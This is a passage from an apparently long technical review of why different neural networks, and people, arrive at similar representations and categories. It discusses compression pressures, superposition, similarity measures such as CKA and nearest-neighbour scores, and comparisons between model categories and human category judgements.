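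This reply supports a conditional kind of convergence, but it explains causes less well. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say that most explanations of this type show how a pattern could have arisen but don't establish that it did arise that way. They also note that researchers usually assume the same needs for every language. Le and colleagues instead estimated needs separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases such as "my mother".

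Even with identical inputs, many different vocabularies can lie on the curve. English has separate words for blue and green, while some other languages have one word for both, and each vocabulary can be efficient for its own value of $\beta$. If the boundaries otherwise match, the English word for a colour determines the other language's word, but the word covering both colours doesn't determine whether the English word is "blue" or "green". Two efficient vocabularies of the same complexity can also have boundaries in different places, as the random colour vocabularies do, and then a word in either vocabulary does not always determine the word in the other.

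## What pushes trained networks toward similar representations

Efficient colour vocabularies resemble one another partly because people have similar eyes and many of the same needs. Artificial neural networks have neither, so any similarity among their representations must come from their data, design and training. Training applies several kinds of compression pressure, but most of them allow many different arrangements of concepts.

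### Where compression enters training

Prediction loss is the most direct source of pressure, since a language model with a lower loss can encode text in fewer bits. But the three learners in the park had different concepts even though their code lengths were equal.

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and the width of a layer also limits how much information it can pass on. A layer with 1,000 units can pass on only 1,000 numbers. But if each number has 16 bits, the layer can still pass on up to 16,000 bits, so the limit is loose.

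Developers often add explicit penalties too, such as weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squares of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that connect its units). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that deep networks tend to find simple functions even without an explicit penalty.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how a penalty on weights affects representations in two-layer linear networks, where the first layer turns the input into a representation and the second turns the representation into an output. Suppose such a network receives two numbers, one for an animal's voice and one for its tail, and has to output the same two numbers. It could copy both numbers in each layer, or it could multiply the voice by 10 and divide the tail by 10 in the first layer, then reverse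 this in the second. The outputs are identical, but the second network's representation separates animals almost entirely by voice. The sum of the squared weights is 4 for the first network and about 200 for the second, so weight decay, which penalises this sum, favours the first.

In general, all networks that solve a task with the smallest possible weights have the same representation, up to rotation and reflection. If the weights can be larger, almost any arrangement is possible. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged a network's representations of a task's items in the shape of an elephant while leaving the outputs correct. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights rules out such arrangements, although requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not. This fits Wentworth's expectation that breadth, meaning tolerance of changes to the weights, helps to explain agreement.

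### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog". A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A narrow layer therefore doesn't necessarily force the network to keep only a few broad concepts.

For example, a layer with a single unit could use 1 for a picture of a dog, −1 for a picture of a teapot and 0 for a picture of neither. If dogs and teapots each appear in 1% of pictures, independently, both appear and cancel out in only one picture in 10,000. A decoder that treats positive numbers as dogs and negative ones as teapots misses only about 1% of the variance in each feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the decoder has to be nonlinear, because a linear one would miss at least half the variance. In larger layers, a linear decoder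 needs the layer's width to grow almost with the square of the number of features present at once. More elaborate decoders need only a width roughly proportional to that number.

Putting dogs and teapots on one unit is compression, but it doesn't produce a tidy concept. The network has no broader category that covers both, and they share a unit only because they rarely occur together. Another network could pair dogs with violins just as well. Researchers call units that respond to several features polysemantic, though Shi and colleagues point out that such units can also arise without superposition, when a network's feature directions don't line up with its units.

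Superposition also weakens one argument for convergence. Wentworth and Lorell expect limited memory to favour natural latents, but their argument depends on a limit on entropy. If the number of units is limited instead, a network can stay within that limit by representing unrelated features with the same units, although the features then interfere with one another.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

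In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed that ordinary training reduces the information that layers keep about their inputs. They measured mutual information in small networks and reported that layers first gained information about the labels, then lost information about the inputs. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and thought it explained why networks perform well on new data.

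Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They found the second phase in networks whose units' outputs level off at −1 and 1, but generally not in networks with the more common rectified linear units, whose outputs have no upper limit. The phase also appeared in training without random batches, and some networks without it still performed well on new data. Part of the problem was how information was measured. A noiseless network with continuous activations need not lose any information, so the researchers had to sort the activations into bins. When units level off, the activations for many different inputs fall into the outermost bins, and those inputs seem to have become indistinguishable. After this exchange, researchers could no longer assume that ordinary training solves the information-bottleneck problem.

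### Three explanations of convergence

Huh and colleagues proposed three reasons why networks might converge anyway:

- Many tasks: fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few.
- Greater capacity: if there is one best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it.
- Simplicity bias: networks prefer simple functions, and larger ones do so more strongly, so they choose from a smaller set of solutions.

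The second explanation predicts more agreement as the limit on capacity loosens, so under that explanation a tight bottleneck can't be the cause of agreement. Two small networks that can't reach the best representation may learn different substitutes. Similarly, the learners who sorted objects by edibility and size disagreed when they had one bit each and agreed completely when they had two.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found some evidence that wider networks learn more similar representations. They trained up to 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points on a plane. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, warn that width and depth can inflate similarity scores. But the final representations that Nielsen and colleagues compared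 had two dimensions at every width, so a larger representation can't explain their result.

The best controlled evidence for the first explanation comes from Park (2026), *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park trained networks to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The networks received only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates. Those trained on a single task learned differently shaped representations, and even networks trained on the same task varied considerably. Networks trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations, even when they had no task in common. Their average similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers measured, where 1 is perfect agreement.

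This goes further than Eisenstat's theorem on condensation, which guarantees shared concepts only for shared questions. But all of Park's tasks depended on the same coordinates, and all the networks had the same architecture. Even with this agreement, not every task used the same map. When Park added 100 invented cities to a network trained on all seven tasks, teaching it angles helped it answer other kinds of question about those cities, but teaching it the distances to them didn't.

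The simplicity explanation depends on what counts as simple. In one task studied by Braun and colleagues, networks had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. Minimizing the size of the weights produced a representation that reflected both the hierarchy and the similarity of the inputs. Minimizing the size of the representation and the output weights instead produced one that reflected only the hierarchy. Each criterion gives a unique answer, but the answer depends on the criterion, much as the shortest program depends on the programming language.

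### A shared table of co-occurrences

Huh and colleagues also proposed what networks might be converging on. Their derivation is for contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The learner represents each observation $a$ as a vector $f(a)$ and scores a pair by the dot product $f(a)\cdot f(b)$. The table of scores for all pairs is its kernel.

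Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and let a share $q$ of the training pairs be genuine. The odds that a given pair is genuine are then

$$\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The learner's loss is lowest when the score is the logarithm of these odds:

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. The second term is the same for every pair. So with enough data and capacity, the kernel depends only on co-occurrence, provided dot products can reproduce the table.

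Suppose one learner sees photographs of events and another reads captions. If every event has its own photograph and its own caption, neither learner loses any information. Photographs, captions and events then have the same co-occurrence probabilities, so both learners reach the same kernel, up to a constant.

An example shows why the observations must lose no information. Suppose dogs and teapots belong in homes, and wolves and trees in forests. All four are equally common, and 80% of nearby pairs come from the same setting. The pointwise mutual information is 0.68 bits for two things from the same setting and −1.32 bits for two things from different settings. Photographs in which all four can be told apart would lead a learner to separate homes from forests, and so would captions that name them. But if the captions record only whether something is an animal, one caption gives no information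 about the next. The pointwise mutual information is then zero for every pair, and the learner has no reason to separate even animals from non-animals.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. To test the idea on colour, they also arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs. The layout roughly matched human judgements of similarity, as did the layout from language models' representations of colour words.

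Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise several objections to this explanation:

- Co-occurrence may differ between datasets and between images and text.
- Representations have a few thousand dimensions at most, while the table covers billions of observations, and there is no known evidence that it is simple enough to fit.
- Many contrastive models also learn a scaling factor for their scores, which changes the best solution.
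- The derivation may not apply to language models and other networks that don't learn by contrasting pairs.

*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but notes that the derivation ends in a statistic of the data, and that treating that statistic as a model of an underlying reality is an extra step. Photographs, like text, partly reflect human habits.

### When nearly equal predictions are not enough

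Another group of theorems starts from what networks predict. Many classifiers and language models give label $y$ a probability of the form

$$p(y\mid x) \propto e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's last representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

Suppose two such networks make exactly the same predictions, their representations have the same number of dimensions, and the vectors of at least one network span the whole space. Then one network's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. This follows because the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities is a linear function of $f(x)$, so with more labels than dimensions, the predictions can provide enough equations to solve for $f(x)$. This is consistent with the park example, because the last representation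 is another way of writing the predictions. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where networks could still use different latent variables.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails when predictions are only nearly equal. Their two-dimensional example places the label vectors around a circle and puts each image close to the vector for its label. A second network does the same with the labels in a different order. As all the label vectors get longer, both networks give almost all the probability for each image to the same label. Their predictions become nearly identical, but the order around the circle still differs. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of how closely the representations were linearly related, which ranges from 0 to 1, stayed at about 0.001.

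The divergence is also the extra code length from using one network's predictions when the other's are correct, so prediction loss gives almost no reason to prefer either arrangement. Nielsen and colleagues found similar rearrangements in real image classifiers. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses, although their losses on test images were almost equal. Because the divergence between these two networks was about 1.1, they show that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but not whether nearly equal predictions would.

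The guarantee returns under a stricter measure of closeness, one that gives very unlikely labels more weight. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the distance between the networks' logits, the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before their conversion to probabilities. If this distance is small enough, the representations must be close to linearly related. A small divergence is sufficient only if no label's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, in which case

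$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000. The factor in front of the divergence is therefore at least 23 million, which makes the bound almost useless in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on pictures of birds to recognise both a bird's class and attributes such as the colour of its crest. They then trained "student" networks to match only the teacher's predictions about class, and human concepts disappeared in the students.

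| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of attributes read from the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Students trained on divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on squared logit distance | 92% | 72% |

The first group of students did their task slightly better than the teacher, but a linear classifier could read almost none of the attributes from their representations. Guessing would give 3% on attributes. However, other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained on ordinary prediction loss. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something besides the loss may cause this similarity, such as how networks learn early in training.

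### A proof for linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that stochastic gradient descent can push deep linear networks toward the same representation. When it trains two such networks, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive inputs transformed by different invertible matrices.

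Most solutions don't have this property. Multiplying one layer's weights by a matrix and the next layer's by its inverse changes the representation between them but not the output. Such networks make identical predictions and have the same loss. However, training in finite steps on random batches acts approximately like an extra penalty on the size of the gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2$$

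Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is the step size. Making a representation larger shrinks the gradient for the weights before it and enlarges the gradient for the weights after it. The penalty is lowest where these two effects balance. At that point the transformation of the inputs cancels out, so both networks reach the same representation.

Ziyin and Chuang note that none of Huh and colleagues' explanations applies here. There is only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so they are equally simple as functions. The representations become similar because training favors some ways of computing that function over others.

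The result is fragile. Like the derivation for contrastive learners, it requires inputs that lose no information, and it fails if each network's inputs contain relevant information that the other's lack. It also fails if the two networks must produce differently transformed labels, so networks trained on different targets may still diverge. Finally, it fails if the training steps are infinitely small, because the solution then depends on the starting weights.

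The result also fails under weight decay, which seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding that small weights make the representation unique. But their networks receive the same inputs. If the inputs are transformed differently, the smallest weights, and therefore the representation, depend on the transformation. According to their formulas, penalizing the size of the representation instead of the first layer's weights would remove this dependence.

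Bangachev and colleagues object that the linear model is too simple to explain practical networks. If every layer has the same representation, the network is equivalent to one with a single layer, so depth makes no difference.

### Shared attributes

Their own explanation is that networks agree because an object has the same few attributes whichever network represents it. Each network has a direction in its representation for each attribute, and it represents an object as roughly a weighted sum of the directions for that object's attributes, plus noise. Only the directions, weights and noise differ between networks.

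To test this, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 representations from text and image models and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. They checked how often two models gave the same item the same ten nearest neighbours. The sparse features usually agreed more than the original representations did, especially between images and text. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if it came from estimation errors due to limited data.

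Superposition lets this explanation account for the effect of capacity. When a network represents more attributes than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and the resulting interference differs from one network to another. Bangachev and colleagues found less overlap in models with more dimensions. A tighter limit on width would then make networks' representations less similar, because it adds interference that the networks don't share.

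The explanation shows how networks that use the same attributes could have similar representations, but it assumes they share those attributes and doesn't explain why they would. When Bangachev and colleagues matched the sparse features of different models, the correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the level expected by chance. That rules out the features being unrelated, but two models could reach that correlation even if many of their features don't match. The largest models in the experiments also had only about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models.

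## How similar the representations of different networks are

Two networks rarely produce the same list of activations for a photograph, and the lists may differ in length. Researchers therefore compare relationships between inputs, such as whether both networks place a husky closer to a wolf than to a teapot. Different ways of scoring these comparisons can give very different results for the same two networks.

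### Neighbours and covariance

The mutual nearest-neighbour score counts shared neighbours. For each input $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to it in network A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ closest in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose that two networks each place four pictures along a line:

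| Network | Wolf | Husky | Poodle | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

With $k=1$, the husky's nearest neighbour is the wolf in network A and the poodle in network B. The other three pictures each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score is 0.75. Unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is one third here.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how strongly the two networks' activations vary together across inputs. For representations $u$ and $v$, its linear version is

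$$\text{CKA}(u,v) = \frac{\lVert \text{Cov}(u,v)\rVert^2}{\lVert \text{Cov}(u)\rVert\,\lVert \text{Cov}(v)\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each representation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. For the four pictures it is 0.99, because the large gap between the animals and the teapot outweighs the disagreement about the husky.

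### The Platonic representation result

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training task and data. They grouped the models by how many tasks from a standard benchmark each could handle. Models that did well on many tasks placed similar sets of images close together in their representations, while weak models differed more.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models processed the pictures, the language models processed the captions, and the score measured whether pictures with similar representations had captions with similar representations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Language models that more closely matched DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also tended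 to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 out of 1. The test used 1,024 pairs and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, which shared about 1.6 of the ten on average. That is 16 times the chance level of about 0.01, but far from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference between the models.

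### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks can score higher on some measures even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is width. When a network has thousands of units and the test has only 1,024 pictures, some activations in one network will match activations in the other by accident. For unrelated representations with $d_A$ and $d_B$ standardised, uncorrelated dimensions, the expected value of the numerator of CKA is

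$$\frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}$$

Once divided by the denominator, the accidental score grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of pictures. The neighbour score has almost no such problem, because its chance level depends on $k$ and $n$ but not on width.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, any of which could match by chance.

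To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one. They recalculated the score many times in this way, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated networks would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score and 1 is the highest possible score. If a pair of networks scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, for example, the calibrated score is 0.2.

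Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement. The remaining CKA correlation of 0.45 could reflect a weaker global trend, though they saw no systematic increase in calibrated CKA as models grew.

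However, the contrast between local and global similarity may be misleading. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the neighbour score ignores distances, whereas CKA depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. The measure finds the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs in each network (the minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two networks share. In the example above, both networks link wolf to husky, husky to poodle and poodle to teapot, so they share every link.

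After calibration, agreement on these links generally increased with model capacity, as agreement on neighbours did. Both trends flattened when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. At the middle one of their stricter settings, a 1% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to 37%. A test this strict would shrink nearly any score, so the flatter trend is weak evidence about whether distances roughly agree. The result for the links shows that convergence isn't confined to close neighbours.

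### Millions of pictures

A calibrated score shows that two networks agree more than they would by chance, but it doesn't measure how detailed the agreement is. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so a vision model and a language model can both pick it. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

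*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. The table gives the resulting scores for DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is below one in a million. But identical representations would match at every level of detail, and these share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the number of pictures alone doesn't explain the fall. Some, but not all, of those pairs came from the same model family, which makes agreement easier.

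When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of pictures, the score stayed about the same as the set grew. With a million pictures, better language models no longer matched DINOv2 more closely when the comparison used the ten nearest neighbours, but they did when it used the nearest 1%.

The original test also gave each picture exactly one caption. Koepke and colleagues used sets with 11 captions for each picture or 12 pictures for each caption, and the score fell as they added captions or pictures, even when they counted any caption for the right picture as a match. They attribute the drop mainly to a defect in the score, which can fall either because networks disagree or because pictures and captions fill their spaces with different densities. A version of the score that adjusts the number of neighbours to the local density stayed stable.

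They also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 levelled off instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense questions. Because they held the vision model fixed, they did not test whether similarity would keep rising if the language and vision models improved together.

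Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They checked whether captions were too short by using descriptions of up to 500 words. Similarity rose with length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of the similarity between two vision models when measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51–58% when measured by the rank correlation of all pairwise distances.

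However, vision and language models also seem to share some of the order within categories. For distances between pictures in the same category, they were 77–85% as similar to each other as two vision models were.

The critiques by Gröger and by Koepke conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures are roughly the nearest 1%, and both groups find agreement at that level. Gröger and colleagues call these neighbourhoods local. Koepke and colleagues call the same agreement coarse because the nearest 1% of 15 million pictures would be 150,000 pictures. Their work on CKA also addresses different questions, since Gröger and colleagues asked whether CKA rises with ability, whereas the comparison with vision models concerns how high CKA is.

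### How much depends on captions and training

Captions are incomplete in different ways. One person who describes a photograph of a park may mention the dog, and another the bench. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, shows how this reduces CKA:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \text{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\text{CKA}^{*}$ is the similarity between the networks' average representations of each scene, and each $A$ is a reliability factor between 0 and 1. If $\text{CKA}^{*}$ is 0.5, single captions have a reliability of 0.6, and the images are perfectly reliable, the measured similarity is 0.3. Averaging the representations of several captions brings $A_{\text{text}}$ closer to 1.

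Kutlu tested the formula on 5,000 video clips, each with 20 captions. An estimate from two captions per clip predicted the similarity with 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters matched vision better than any of the language models with seven billion, but after correction it matched vision less well than the Pythia family of language models on the video clips. A ranking based on single captions therefore partly reflects how sensitive each model is to wording. The correction applies only to CKA, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' neighbour scores comes from incomplete captions.

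How a network is trained can matter more than its size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text model with 109 million parameters to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same scene. On the original Wikipedia test, it scored 0.184 for similarity to DINOv2's representations, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. The training text doesn't explain the difference, because next-token prediction on the same text reached only 0.111.

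They also prove that separately trained networks of this type learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same states of the world. The proof assumes unlimited data, a single best solution up to rotation, and observations that each fully identify the state of the world, which real captions don't. Still, the experiment weakens the idea that similarity to vision models is mainly a by-product of general ability, because the closest match came from a small, specialised model.

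### Molecules and simulated worlds

Scientific models learn from other kinds of data, such as the positions of atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, most built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take three-dimensional coordinates as input, while others take text strings that encode a molecule's structure.

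As models of materials became better at predicting energy, their representations became more similar to those of the best model. Representations of small molecules were also similar across the two kinds of input, with higher similarity scores than Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language. The higher scores are plausible because a molecule's string encodes nearly all the structural information relevant to that dataset, whereas a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

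The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other strong models. On familiar materials, two models with different designs trained on the same dataset had more similar representations than two models with the same design trained on different datasets.

Nearly all the materials models did badly on large molecules unlike anything in their training data, yet their representations contained much the same information. The representations had all lost details that the task required. They were more similar to each other than on familiar materials by a global measure, but less similar by a neighbour-based measure. High similarity can therefore mean that networks have failed in the same way.

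A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained such models for five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope. In each model, a fixed vision network turned images into activations, and a newly trained predictor forecast the next activations.

During training, predictors attached to three kinds of vision transformer (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) generally became more similar to a reference predictor. A predictor attached to ResNet, an older type of vision network, remained dissimilar to the reference. The similarity usually fell once the predictors began to transform the activations, then often rose as training continued, so it was not simply carried over from the vision networks. With longer training it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so it did not steadily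 approach complete agreement.

Li and colleagues also tested whether one predictor could use another's representation. They used stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through small trained adapters, while everything else stays fixed. In the simpler maze, the combined networks succeeded 72–90% of the time.

Results were uneven on a harder task with a wall. Early layers from DINOv2's predictor followed by late layers from SigLIP's succeeded 62% of the time, and the reverse combination succeeded 64% of the time. When the early layers came from MAE's predictor, success fell to 2% with DINOv2's late layers and to zero with SigLIP's. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MAE's predictor succeeded 56% of the time by itself. Translation in one direction may also lose information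 that translation in the other direction preserves.

### Translation without paired examples

Stitching and neighbour scores both require giving the two networks the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' embeddings using a separate collection of a million texts for each model, without any matched pairs of vectors.

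The method trains a translator that maps vectors from both models into a shared space and back out. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make this harder. The translator must also return each vector to roughly its original value after a round trip and preserve the similarities between vectors. These conditions help exclude wrong mappings, since many mappings could make the translated vectors resemble genuine ones overall.

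Jha and colleagues tested a translation by checking whether its closest match was the vector for the correct text. For pairs of text models built on different base networks, the results were:

| Texts to translate | Number of candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

Untranslated vectors produced almost no correct matches between these models on the type of text used in training, so vec2vec had found a real correspondence. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was correct 0–72% of the time.

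The method was also unstable. Jha and colleagues trained it from several random starting points and kept the best result. In one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when they removed any one of the main training conditions. With 10,000 vectors from the source model instead of a million, accuracy was 1%. These failures show that a translation between two representations can exist but be hard to find. They don't show that the shared structure is absent, because a better search might find it.

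### What each measure can show about concepts

| Measure | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | The same inputs are close together at the chosen level of detail | Finer distinctions and exact distances |
| CKA | The networks agree on the largest differences between inputs | Smaller differences that may matter to a concept |
| Stitching | One network's later layers can use another's representation through an adapter | Which concepts the later layers use |
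| Unpaired translation | Vectors correspond closely enough to identify individual inputs | Which parts of a vector carry a particular concept |

None of these measures directly tests whether two networks put a category's boundary in the same place. Two networks that both used network A's positions for the four pictures would have a neighbour score and a CKA of 1, even if one applied "dog" to the husky and the poodle and the other applied it only to the poodle.

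A low score doesn't prove that networks lack shared concepts either. Two networks can hold the same information but weight it differently, as the networks that copied an animal's voice and tail did, and their nearest neighbours may then differ. Koepke and colleagues' results therefore show that vision and language models organise details differently, but not that they lack the concepts needed to express each other's details.

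It can also be unclear what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A state that usually occurs when a dog is present may also occur when someone sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent "dog" and be wrong when the animal is a horse, or it could represent "dog or horse in poor light". Finding this state in two networks doesn't settle which description is right. Landau and Keren argue that researchers must also study what later parts of a system do with the state, and how this contributes to success or failure at a task.

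## How closely language and vision models match human categories

Different networks could learn similar categories that still differ from people's. Since the 1970s, psychologists have recorded how people sort and compare everyday things, so researchers can give a model the same items and compare the answers. Models reproduce broad categories such as birds and fruit fairly well. They match people's judgments less closely on which birds are typical, and they often seem to group objects on a different basis.

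### Broad categories and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared more than 40 models with three classic sets of human judgements, published by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. The judgements cover which items belong to a category and how typical they are of it. For instance, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The models ranged from word2vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, to language models with 72 billion parameters.

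To get a vector for a word, the researchers put it into a neutral sentence ("This is a robin") and averaged the activations for its tokens. They then grouped the vectors using k-means, which sorts them into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector lies close to its cluster's centre. Adjusted mutual information measures how well the clusters match the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models scored about 0.55. With two categories of equal size, that score would mean that about nine words in ten were in the right cluster.

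Agreement depended heavily on the layer and usually peaked in the middle or later ones. In the input layer, Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.04 on all three datasets. Picking the best of many layers inflates the score, as it does in comparisons between networks, but this is unlikely to explain a rise from near zero to 0.55.

Shani and colleagues measured how closely the vector for an item, such as "robin", matched the direction of the vector for its category, such as "bird", and correlated the results with human typicality ratings. The table gives the range of correlations across the three datasets.

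| Model | Input layer | Layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 to 0.44 | (has only one layer) |
| CLIP's text network | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.25 to 0.38 | −0.12 to 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 to 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.05 |

Encoders such as BERT read the text on both sides of a word, while decoders such as Llama predict each token from the text before it. Encoders generally matched human categories better than decoders many times their size, and this held when the researchers compared model families with matched training data. Larger models did not consistently match human categories better in English, but they did in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, probably because small models had learned too little from the limited text in those languages.

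The broad categories also appear early. OLMo-7B, whose developers released copies from throughout its training, reached 80% of its final agreement with human categories by step 100,000 of 557,000. It makes sense that a learner under compression pressure would learn broad categories before finer distinctions within them, since telling birds from furniture helps predict far more text than telling typical birds from atypical ones.

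### Different standards of efficiency

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people. They scored each set of categories by the rate-distortion sum $I(X;C) + \beta D$, with $\beta$ set to 1, where $X$ is the item, $C$ is its category, and $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

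This result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that human vocabularies are nearly optimal codes, because the two lines of research measure error differently. In the work on colour names, error is the difference in human perception between the colour a speaker saw and the colour a listener imagines. Here, error is distance in the model's own space. K-means chooses its clusters to make that distance small, whereas the human categories come from people who had no access to that space.

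Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with an eagle at 0, a sparrow at 1, a bat at 2 and a dog at 7. With two clusters, k-means groups the bat with the birds and scores 1.31, where lower is better. The human categories group the bat with the dog and score 4.25. If the space reflected anatomy and placed the bat at 6, the human categories would score 1.25, and grouping the bat with the birds would score 5.98. The score measures how well categories fit a particular space, so it can't establish that people compress less efficiently in general.

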